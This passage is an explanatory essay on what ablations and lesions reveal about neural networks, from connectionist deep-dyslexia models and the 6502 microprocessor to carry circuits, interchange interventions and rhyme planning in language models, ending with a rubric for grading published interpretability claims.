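| Clean-up to meaning units | 49 | 6.1% | 61.2% | 32.7% | 0% |
| None (words picked at random) | – | 29.9% | 6.2% | 11.8% | 52.2% |

If the damaged network had picked words at random, more than half of its errors would have been unrelated to the right word, but few were. To judge whether visual errors were unusually common, Hinton and Shallice compared them with unrelated errors. Random picking gives about 0.6 visual errors for each unrelated one. Damage between the intermediate and meaning units gave 2.3, but this was based on only seven visual errors and three unrelated ones. In the original network, all three kinds of related error were more common than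 chance after every type of lesion except cutting the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, which also did the least harm.

The visual errors that follow damage near the output are the most misleading. Hinton and Shallice damaged only the part of the network that deals with meaning, but it still made visual errors. Anyone who heard a patient make such an error, such as reading CAT as "cot", would suspect a problem with recognising letters.

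### Why damaged states end up at a neighbour

Suppose meanings lie along a line, with CAT at 10, DOG at 14 and the boundary between their basins at 12. In the intact network, the letters of CAT first produce a state at 11, and the feedback moves it to 10. Damage early in the network might shift that first state to 13. Damage to the clean-up units might leave it at 11 but move the boundary to 10.5. The network would answer "dog" in both cases, so nobody could tell from the answer alone which part was damaged.

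Plaut and Shallice explain the visual errors in a similar way. CAT and COT look alike, so they start from similar patterns, and the boundary between their basins keeps them separate. If damage to the clean-up units moves that boundary, the normal starting pattern for CAT can end up at COT.

This weakens one interpretation of G.R.'s errors, that he understood CANARY but then failed to find the word for it. The network also makes semantic errors when the damage comes before the meaning units, so such errors do not show that the fault comes after meaning is processed, though they do show that the system organises its answers by meaning.

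Plaut and Shallice then tested five other designs, including one with fewer units but every possible connection between layers, one with clean-up units attached to the intermediate units, and one with no separate clean-up units. The three kinds of error appeared together in all five, apart from a few lesions that caused hardly any errors. The result also held when they used a different learning method, and when they added and lesioned a second network that turned meanings into speech sounds. The original network also made more mixed errors than separate visual and semantic tendencies would produce, but two of the five new designs did not.

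### The dispute about attractors

Blanc, McAuley and Wiles (1997), in *Are Attractors Necessary in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, trained a network without feedback on the same 40 words. Each unit computes its value only once, so the network cannot settle into an attractor. It still made visual, semantic and mixed errors at above-chance rates wherever they damaged it. They concluded that attractors are not the fundamental cause of this mix of errors, and that damage to a mapping between similar patterns is enough to produce it.

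Their paper is one page long and gives no error counts, so it does not show whether this network made as many errors as the earlier ones, or in what proportions. They also used Hinton and Shallice's scoring rule, which assigns a damaged pattern to the nearest word if it is close enough. An attractor does much the same, so the scoring rule may have done part of the cleaning up.

Attractors seem to affect how often a damaged network gives a wrong word rather than no answer. Plaut and Shallice cut 30% of the connections from the intermediate to the meaning units. This caused wrong words on 4.1% of trials in a design with clean-up units at the level of meaning, but none in the design that did its clean-up earlier, because nothing after the lesion could turn a distorted pattern into a word. McLeod, Plaut and Shallice (2001) later argued that attractors also explain a paradoxical pattern of errors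 that people make when printed words are degraded.

The disagreement about attractors matters little for interpreting an ablation. On either account, the kind of error depends on how the network arranges its words and meanings, and damage in many places can produce it.

### What the proportions still reveal

Damage at every location caused the same kinds of error, but the proportions varied with the location. In Plaut and Shallice's copy of the original network, damage to the first set of connections caused 1.23 visual errors for every semantic one, while damage to either later set caused 0.19. In all five other designs, damage to early connections also caused more visual errors than semantic ones.

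These proportions can help locate the damage. Suppose a researcher knows that either the first or the second set of connections in the table is damaged, and sees three visual errors, four mixed, two semantic and one unrelated. If the errors are independent, together they favour the first set by about 17 to 1. A single semantic error alone would favour the second set, but only by 1.7 to 1.

Trials with no answer can also help distinguish lesions that lead to similar accuracy. When Hinton and Shallice removed all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network got 40% of words right. When it gave no answer, its internal pattern was still closest to the right category 92% of the time, against 20% by chance. When they removed 30% of the connections from the letters, the network got 35% of words right, but when there was no answer, the pattern was closest to the right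 category only 48% of the time.

One of the most specific results was an accident. When the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units were damaged, the network read 75% of food words correctly and at most 34% of the words in any other category. No other lesion had this effect, so the result would pass a comparison with ablations elsewhere. But the same lesion did not spare food words in a second copy of the network, which had started from different random weights. The pattern may be specific to the first copy's weights, and it does not show that clean-up units have anything to do with food.

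### Four ways to drop a carry

Ablating a component of a network that adds numbers could produce the error a researcher predicted even if the component does not compute carries. The table gives four ways this could happen.

| What the component really did | Why the sums are ten too low | What would expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Something unrelated to carrying | The network drops carries whenever anything damages it | Matched ablations elsewhere cause the same error |
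| Kept a later part in its normal working range | The later part, which adds the carries, stops working properly | The error changes or disappears with another replacement value |
| Supplied something that many tasks need | Carrying is the first of those tasks to fail | Tasks without carries fail too, perhaps at a higher dose |
| Passed on a carry that another part had computed | The carry never arrives | The carry is still present before the ablated component |

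The first row describes a default output, an answer the system tends to give under almost any damage. Semantic neighbours are default outputs in the reading network, as are repetition loops in small language models, which often fall into them even when intact. The best defence of lesion methods is that a default output is not an error signature, because the definition excludes errors that comparable ablations elsewhere also cause. By that standard, reading CAT as "dog" is not a signature of any part of the reading network, though a particular mixture of errors might be.

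That defence works only if the researcher has made enough comparable and equally severe ablations in enough different places. Plaut and Shallice found that more severe lesions produced a higher proportion of unrelated errors, so if the control ablations are milder than the target ablation, a default output could look specific to the target.

### The howling radio

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Gregory compared the brain with a radio. Removing a resistor may make the radio howl, but that does not mean the resistor's function was to suppress howling. Gregory repeated the comparison in an interview for Web of Stories, where he complained that when the loss of a brain region produces a symptom, many neurologists conclude that the region had been preventing it.

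A radio howls when some of an amplifier's output leaks back into its input and the amplifier boosts it again. The noise comes from the remaining parts working under abnormal conditions. Some early radios did contain capacitors that designers had added to stop this feedback, so a part whose removal causes a howl could be a suppressor, but it could also be a resistor that sets the amplifier's voltage.

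Off-distribution activations can have the same effect in a neural network by making an intact later part behave abnormally. The patient G.R. read SYMPATHY as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony", and researchers had generally assumed that such an error needs two lesions, one causing the visual mistake and the other the semantic one. But Plaut and Shallice's models made errors of this type after a single lesion to the part that turns letters into meanings. The damaged part produced something close to the meaning of a similar-looking word, and the intact speech network then introduced the semantic error by mapping that imprecise meaning to a related word.

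Changing the replacement value is the most direct way to test whether it caused the error, because errors that come only from missing information should stay much the same. Recording activations in the later part of the model also helps, because they may fall outside their usual range only when the error occurs.

Defenders of lesion methods can reply that "howl suppressor" was never a serious hypothesis, because it only renames the symptom. Nobody derived it from an account of how radios work, and it would fit any part whose removal caused a howl. The missing carry in Kruthoff's networks is different, because addition needs a step that adds carries, and the size of the error follows from leaving that step out. This reply works well when the intact system clearly needs the proposed function. It is weaker for vague functions such as "keeps the text on topic", which researchers can easily invent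 after seeing a model go off topic.

### Donkey Kong transistors and blistered hands

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, removed one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

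Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. A researcher who followed the usual reasoning might call a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", a label Jonas and Kording describe as grossly misleading. These transistors help to carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and are not specific to any game.

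The experiment is a fair warning about selective deficits, but it did not test error signatures, because Jonas and Kording recorded only whether each game started. The wrong values that the chip computed after losing part of an adder might have been much more revealing. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step. Networks that can only add come close to this, but a large language model does not, since even for a short sum it must read the prompt, find the numbers and write the answer in the right format.

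They also deny that locating a function amounts to understanding it. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* illustrates this with a neuropsychologist who collects computers hit with a hammer. She finds that the computers that don't display a proper picture all have damaged video cards, but she still cannot explain how a computer works.

A double dissociation does not solve the problem of shared parts. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines two athletes with blisters. One has practised the javelin too much and can no longer throw it, but can still put the shot. The other has practised the shot too much and has the opposite problem. Both events use almost the whole body, and the same hand, but the javelin and the shot press on slightly different patches of skin. If the athletes' bodies were invisible, so that we saw only flying javelins and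 shots, we might wrongly conclude that the two events depend on separate systems.

Chater also shows that the two tasks need not differ even in this small way. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both involve standing up and using the right hand. If the right hand is injured, people can pick fruit with the left but cannot write with it. If their legs are injured, they can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. The dissociation arises only because each task has a substitute for a different injured part. The same could happen in a language model if self-repair restored performance on one task but not another.

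Plaut and Shallice produced a double dissociation of this type in a trained network that had no separate stores for concrete and abstract words. They gave concrete words more features of meaning, so concrete words benefited more from the clean-up units. Damage to the direct route from letters to meaning harmed performance on abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up connections harmed performance on concrete words more.

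To find out whether several functions share a component, researchers need to test tasks that the proposed function does not cover. If removing a transistor from a processor breaks the game Donkey Kong, it should also break other programs that rely on the same operation. For a component that supposedly handles carries in addition, useful tests might include comparing two numbers or copying one of them, because neither needs a carry.

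The best reply to Chater is that these double dissociations do reveal real differences, both between the patches of skin and between the direct route and the clean-up units. The mistake was to name each part after the task that failed. Chater accepts that even a single dissociation can be strong evidence when whole classes of models cannot reproduce it. His example is patients who still read familiar words well but have trouble with invented ones, a pattern that is difficult to reproduce with some network models of reading. The way a task fails would also help identify what a part does. If the javelin slips out of the athlete's hand, we would suspect the grip before the ability to throw.

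### Cut wires and broken gates

*Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* points out that the traditional inference from dissociations to a system's parts assumes that the parts are separate and that damage can affect one at a time. In *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) damaged an electrical circuit that meets both conditions, and the inference still failed.

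The circuit can do two tasks with a stream of the letters a and b. In repetition, it outputs each letter as it arrives. In rehearsal, it keeps outputting the letter that arrived at a chosen moment and ignores the rest. Chater and Ganis cut each wire and damaged each logic gate in various ways. Five lesions spoiled only repetition, nine spoiled only rehearsal and 16 spoiled both. The circuit has no separate module for either task, although these results would suggest one for each. It is a type of flip-flop, the component that stores a single bit in computer memory, and it has two AND gates, two OR gates and three NOT gates.

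The OR gates form a loop that holds the current letter. When the control signal is on, one AND gate can switch the stored letter to b and the other can switch it back to a. When the signal is off, neither AND gate does anything, so the loop keeps its letter. The same parts therefore serve both tasks.

Suppose the circuit starts out holding an a. If it can't switch back to a, repetition fails because the output stays at b after the first b. Rehearsal still works because it needs at most one switch, from a to b. If the circuit can't switch to b, it never leaves a and both tasks fail. The two AND gates do mirror-image jobs, so only the starting letter explains why losing one causes a selective deficit and losing the other a general one.

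A cut wire can also cause the same error as a broken gate. Chater and Ganis assumed that a cut wire delivers a zero to the next component. A gate whose output is stuck at zero does the same, so we can't tell from the errors whether the damaged part computes a signal or only carries it. Language models have the same ambiguity, because some attention heads only pass on what other components have computed, as happens when GPT-J does addition.

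Researchers can check whether a component only passes along a signal by looking for that signal earlier in the network. If a probe can read the carry from the activations before the ablated head, the head was probably not the first component to compute it. The probe result only suggests this, because a probe may find information that the network never uses. Ablating earlier components along the path, back to the one that computes the carry, should also produce the same dropped carry.

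Defenders can fairly say that carrying a signal is also a function. A sum that is exactly ten too low still suggests which signal is missing, even if it doesn't show where the network computed that signal. Damage that does more than silence a part can sometimes show whether the part computes a signal or only carries it. A wire can only deliver its signal or fail to, but Chater and Ganis point out that a damaged AND gate could in principle become any of 16 two-input gates, with very different effects on the tasks.

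The most informative errors in their experiment were two that none of their modular models could explain. One lesion made the circuit swap every a and b, so it repeated "aabab" as "bbaba". In rehearsal, its output flipped endlessly between a and b. This happens when the NOT gate just before the output stops inverting its signal. Swapping the letters back would fully correct the repeated stream, so the error shows which operation is missing.

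But when the NOT gate on the other side of the loop fails in the same way, the circuit outputs only a's in repetition and again flips between a and b in rehearsal. Both gates have lost the same operation, but only the first gate's failure produces an error that looks like a missing NOT. Its mistake goes straight to the output, while the second gate's mistake has to pass through other gates first.

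## Testing the conclusion with a second intervention

An ablation shows what a network does when a signal is missing. After finding an error signature, a researcher can restore the signal, set it to the wrong value, or remove a second component as well. The hypothesis that a component supplies the carry makes a separate prediction for each of these tests, so it can still fail even if the ablation produced the expected error.

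| Test | What it can show | Result that counts against the carry hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Restore only the carry signal | Whether losing that signal is enough to cause the errors | Sums stay ten too low |
| Substitute the component's activation from another input | Whether later layers get the value of the carry from this component | The tens digit does not follow the other input's carry |
| Ablate a second component | How the two components work together | The combined error does not fit the proposed arrangement |
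| Repeat on new inputs and independently trained networks | Whether the finding is general | The pattern appears only in the original test |

### Restoring the missing signal

Restoring part of what an ablation removed is more informative than restoring all of it, which only checks the software because the network is then intact again. Suppose a researcher replaces a component's output with its average, and the network then answers 552 to 347 + 215. The researcher thinks one direction in the output distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without one, so they restore the component's normal value along that direction and leave the rest at the average. If the answer returns to 562, losing that one signal was enough to cause the error. Restoring a random direction by the same amount should leave the answer at 552, and restoring the carry direction on 312 + 245, which needs no carry, should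 leave the answer at 557.

A correction test, such as Kruthoff's addition of one to each wrong digit, changes only the finished answer. In a restoration test, the rest of the network has to use the restored signal, so the test also shows that the later parts still work.

Restoration can also reveal components that ablation missed. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small transformers, mostly with two or three layers, to add, subtract or do both. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. The researchers mapped the nodes (attention heads or MLP layers at a single token position) that mattered by ablating them one at a time. They then kept the mapped nodes and replaced all the others with their averages.

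In a model that added five-digit numbers, 48 of 152 nodes retained 94% of normal accuracy, while 48 random nodes retained none. In a six-digit model that could also subtract, the mapped nodes retained 89% of the accuracy on addition, but only about half on subtractions with a positive answer and about 37% on those with a negative answer. The map was evidently missing something that subtraction needs. Restoring about ten more nodes, mainly attention heads in the last layer, brought subtraction back to at least 94%. Restoring random nodes instead made little difference until about 80 were restored.

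The missing heads delivered the borrow, the one that a column takes from its neighbour in subtraction. When Quirke and colleagues replaced the whole group's output with that from a question with the opposite borrow, the answer digit changed every time. Replacing a single head's output did almost nothing, which is why single ablations had missed these heads. In an eight-digit model, one head was mostly responsible for delivering the borrow. Each result comes from a single trained model.

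### A function without a signature

A component can perform a function and still leave no error signature when a researcher ablates it alone. In an invented example, three heads each send a signal of 1 when a carry is due, and a later MLP adds the carry if the total exceeds 1.5.

| Heads silenced | Total signal | Answer to 347 + 215 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 562 |
| 1 | 2 | 562 |
| 2 | 1 | 552 |
| 3 | 0 | 552 |

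Ablating any one head causes no errors because the heads together send the MLP more signal than it needs. This is not self-repair, because the remaining heads' outputs do not change.

Quirke and colleagues found an arrangement much like this in the four models they studied most closely. The MLP that combines the carry with a column's own digits acts like a switch. When they changed its carry input gradually, its output jumped from one digit to the next.

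They also tested carries that pass through several columns. In 347 + 258, where the tens column sums to 9, the units column determines whether the hundreds column receives a carry. If we replace the carry signal with the one from 347 + 251, whose units sum to 8, the hundreds digit should change from 6 to 5. Such swaps changed only the affected digit, and swaps between questions with the same deciding carry did not change it. No single node was necessary, and ablations did serious harm only when they removed a whole class of nodes with the same function. The gap between removing one node and removing the class grew with the number of digits. The researchers acknowledge they have not shown whether any one head selects the deciding column.

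Ablating two components together can show how they are connected. The table gives the expected answers to 347 + 215 under three arrangements, assuming that the units digit becomes 0 if nothing supplies it.

| Arrangement | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computes the carry and B passes it on | 552 | 552 | 552 |
| A and B both deliver the carry, and either is enough | 562 | 562 | 552 |
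| A supplies the carry and B the units digit | 552 | 560 | 550 |

Only the double ablation reveals the function in the middle row, though it adds nothing in the top row. It needs its own matched control because removing any two components does more damage than removing one.

### Swapping in the activation from another sum

An interchange intervention replaces a component's activation on one input, the base, with its activation on another, the source. Resampling and counterfactual ablation do the same thing, but here the researcher predicts a specific new answer. The network's answer to the base b becomes M(b, h(s)), where h(s) is the component's output on the source s. If the hypothesis is correct, this should match the answer that the proposed algorithm would give to b if one of its variables took its value from s. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the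 two answers agree.

This test has two advantages over an ablation. First, it replaces the component's output with one the component produces on another input, although that output may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the network's state. Second, it can test predictions in both directions, since a swap should add a carry as readily as it removes one.

Baeumel and colleagues used such swaps to test whether language models work out each digit of a sum separately. Llama 3 treats a number such as 578 as one token, so it has to produce all three digits at once. For each MLP neuron, they measured how strongly its activity depended on the two digits in a given column:

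score = variation between different pairs of digits / variation within the same pair.

Neurons with high scores for the units column formed the units circuit, and the researchers used the same procedure to find the tens and hundreds circuits. For the base 347 + 231 = 578 and the source 261 + 512 = 773, swapping only the units circuit should give 573. For each circuit, the researchers tested 200 pairs of sums without carries. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to the predicted one.

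| Model | Units circuit | Tens circuit | Hundreds circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers tried seven thresholds for circuit membership and reported the best one for each circuit. The circuits also included about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B. Still, a general disturbance is unlikely to change one digit to a predicted value and leave the other two unchanged.

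The swaps also caused some unexplained errors. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units circuit lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points and raised that of the predicted answer by 31. Other mixtures of the base and source digits gained about 18 points. The remaining 30 points must have gone to answers that were not a mixture of the two sums.

### Does the units circuit send the carry?

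None of these sums needed a carry, so Baeumel and colleagues ran a further test with sources that did. The base was again 347 + 231 = 578, and the source was 347 + 415 = 762, where the units column sums to 12. Each explanation of what the units circuit does predicts a different answer after the swap.

| Answer after the swap | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| 578 | The swap had no effect |
| 572 | The circuit sets the units digit, and something else handles the carry |
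| 582 | The circuit sets the units digit and also sends the carry |
| 562 | The swap moved the tens digit too |
| 762 | The swap moved the whole answer |

The probability of 572 rose the most, and that of 582 rose much less. Likewise, with the source 347 + 482 = 829, swapping the tens circuit favoured 528 over 628, which includes a carry into the hundreds. The researchers concluded that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry.

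The evidence for this is weaker than for the digit circuits. It comes from only one model, Llama 3 8B, with 200 pairs for each test. The researchers published graphs of the probabilities but did not report how often 572 became the model's answer. The percentages for the three models above do not apply here because they come from sums without carries.

The choice of neurons also limits the conclusion. Baeumel and colleagues selected the units circuit using sums in which no column reached ten. A neuron that becomes active only when the units reach ten would have shown no variation on those sums, so it could not have been selected. The result shows that the neurons that set the units digit do not also send the carry, but it doesn't show where the carry is, and neighbouring neurons in the same layers may compute it.

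### A carry or a tens digit?

An interchange intervention can give the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found an example while building *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of locating variables inside language models. One of their tasks was to find the carry in sums of two-digit numbers. The base 17 + 75 = 92 needs a carry. The table shows the predicted answer for two sources that don't.

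| What the swapped activation contains | Source 11 + 71 = 82 | Source 30 + 47 = 77 |
|---|---|---|
| The carry | 82 | 82 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 82 | 72 |
| The whole answer | 82 | 77 |

The source 11 + 71 differs from the base in the carry but has the same tens digits in both numbers, so the carry completely determines the tens digit of the answer. Swapping in activations from this source therefore cannot distinguish the carry from that digit. With sources of this kind, the middle layers of Llama-3.1 8B appeared to contain the carry. The effect disappeared with random sources, and Mueller and colleagues concluded that they had probably found the answer's tens digit instead.

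A single accuracy score can hide this problem. The benchmark used equal numbers of the two kinds of source, and the best method scored 54% on Llama when averaged over layers. An activation that contained only the tens digit would score a little over 50%, because it would give the predicted answer on every pair of the first kind. The best layer scored 65%, which the researchers regard as only a faint sign of success. They found nothing better than chance in the smaller Gemma-2 2B. The models may have no separate carry variable, or they may represent it in a form these methods cannot find.

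The swaps that changed only the deciding carry leave the same question open, because the affected answer digit changed along with the carry. Quirke and colleagues reduced the risk of confusing the two by also swapping signals on the connections into the MLP that combines the carry with the column's digits. A more direct check would use a source that also changes the other digits. Researchers should list what else the activation might contain and choose sources that would produce a different answer under each possibility.

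### Changing a planned rhyme

The same approach works on generated text if the hypothesis names a specific word. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended with "rabbit". Researchers can interpret some patterns in the model's internal state, called features, as single concepts. The features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word, without much forethought until it needed the rhyme.

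When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended with "habit". This resembles an error signature, since the model no longer produced "rabbit" but still produced a word that rhymed and made sense. But the suppression might only have made "rabbit" less likely when the model reached the end of the line, so the researchers also injected a different word, "green", at the line break. The model then wrote a line that led up to "green", even though "green" does not rhyme with "grab it".

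The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. Some of the other lines may have been near misses, since one ended with "hare" after "rabbit" was injected. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) notes that the same intervention had no effect at other positions in the text, which suggests that the planned word matters at the line break. It also notes that features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems investigated, so the model may often rhyme in some other way.

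Jacopin repeated the test on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts were four-line poems that lacked only the final word. In one, the natural rhyme was with "about", and Jacopin suppressed the features for that rhyme and injected "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" was about 0.00000005 everywhere except at the last position, where it rose to 46%. Across 136 such tests on Gemma, the injection had its greatest effect at the last position in 70%. (This 70% is a measure of location, unlike the success rate for Claude.)

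At that position, though, the rhyme is the next word, so changing it is not evidence of planning. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin reports that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models, so the experiment reproduced the general pattern of the original result but not the part that supported planning.

Other work suggests that the finding depends on the model. *What's the Plan?* (2026) reports that simpler forms of steering can change the rhyme in many models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds that models in the Qwen3 family, with up to 14 billion parameters, often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom plan far ahead.

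### Tables of components and tasks

Researchers can test for a double dissociation by ablating several components separately and measuring accuracy on several tasks each time. If the components are specialised, ablating one should lower accuracy on its own task and leave accuracy on the others high. Feucht and colleagues used this design in their copying study, ablating two groups of heads.

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a larger table for Gemma 2 2B. They grouped features that became active together and treated each group as a component for a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city". The intact model answered every question correctly in all three tasks: recalling facts about countries, translating words, and transforming verbs, for example into the past tense. The table shows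 the model's accuracy after ablations.

| Components ablated | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The components for country facts are selective, because removing them left almost everything else intact, whereas removing the components for verbs damaged all three tasks by similar amounts. When the ablated components and the test belong to the same task, the figures exclude the questions that the ablation targeted. The 100% in the top left cell therefore means that performance on questions about other countries or facts was unaffected, not that the ablation had no effect. The table can't establish a double dissociation without evidence about the targeted questions.

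The wrong answers provide some of that evidence. When asked for the capital of China, the intact model gave Beijing a probability of 97%. After Deng and colleagues ablated the China component, the model's leading answers were other capitals, with Madrid at 39% and Warsaw at 10%. After they ablated the component for capital cities, its leading answers included "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai". The model had lost the country in the first case and the relation in the second. However, they had chosen these components partly because removing them changed the answers in this way, so the errors are not independent evidence.

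A second intervention on differently worded questions is a fairer test. The researchers ablated the component for one country and amplified the component for another. For example, the model answered "English" when asked about the language of China with the Nigeria component amplified. On the country questions, the model gave the predicted answer 96% of the time when the researchers changed the country, 93% when they changed the relation, and 90% when they changed both. For verbs, the rates were only 48%, 23% and 19%, consistent with the poor selectivity of the verb components.

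Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, condense a two-by-two table into one number. Let d₁ and d₂ be the falls in accuracy on the task that each ablation targets, and let c₁ and c₂ be the falls on the other task. The double dissociation index is

DDI = max(min(d₁, d₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0).

If one ablation lowers the score on its target task by 60 points and on the other task by 10, and the second lowers the score on its own target task by 50 points and on the other by 5, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The index is positive only if the smaller drop on a target task exceeds the larger drop on a non-target task.

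The same study suggests that a table without selective rows may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong units. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 256 neurons on 11 tasks. In one type of network, they compared the task of responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with the task of choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Ablating sets of neurons gave an index of 0.00. Ablating subspaces, which are sets of directions that cut across neurons, gave 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles and 0.47 when they did not. The researchers had trained the subspaces to separate the tasks but measured the effects on new data.

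Their results for language models are less direct. They separated grammar and meaning into different subspaces in models such as GPT-2 XL, but tested the separation by searching each subspace for similar sentences. This shows that the two kinds of information can be separated. It doesn't show that a model would write grammatical nonsense if meaning were removed, or sensible but ungrammatical text if grammar were removed.

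A component can also have a specific function that several tasks share. Quirke and colleagues initialized one of their networks from a network that could only add, then trained it to subtract as well. After training, 42 of its 48 nodes served addition, 40 served subtraction with positive answers and 29 served subtraction with negative answers. Many combined the two digits of a column in all three kinds of question. Removing such a node would damage every task in the table, but recording the wrong answers in each cell can show whether the same operation failed in every task.

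### New inputs and new networks

New inputs should differ from the originals in ways that the proposed function does not depend on, such as the wording of the question or the size of the numbers.

Repeating the analysis on independently trained networks tests whether the mechanism is specific to one set of weights. The researcher has to look for the same function, which may be in a different place in each network. Quirke and colleagues found nodes for every step of their proposed algorithm in all 27 of their accurate networks that could add. But different heads did the same job in different networks, and some networks split a job between two heads. Ablating the same numbered head in each network would have suggested, wrongly, that the mechanism did not replicate. The evidence across the whole set of networks comes mostly from an automated search with ablations, since the detailed swaps covered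 only four networks.

### Grading a published claim

1. Write the claim as a component, or a group of components, and an operation. List the most plausible rival explanations.
2. Check whether the researchers predicted a specific wrong answer and counted how often the ablated network gave it. Ignore any errors that they used to choose the component.
3. Check that the intact network and matched ablations do not produce the same error.
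4. Look for a swap or restoration that produced the predicted answer on inputs where the rivals predict a different one.
5. Look at other tasks. If they fail in the same way, the function is probably broader than the claim says.
6. Look for the same result on new inputs and in independently trained networks.

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Weak | Performance falls, perhaps only on some inputs |
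| Moderate | A predicted error that passes step 3, or a second intervention that passes step 4 |
| Strong | Both |
| Strong and general | Both, with the replications in step 6 |

A redundant component can pass step 4 as part of a group even if ablating it alone produces no signature, so that lack of a signature should not lower the grade. The China component in Gemma 2 2B gets a moderate grade because its errors helped to select it, but the later swaps worked on new questions. The claim that Llama 3 8B handles carries outside its units circuit gets a moderate grade at best. The test did compare 572 with 582, but only in one model and without a published count of the answers.
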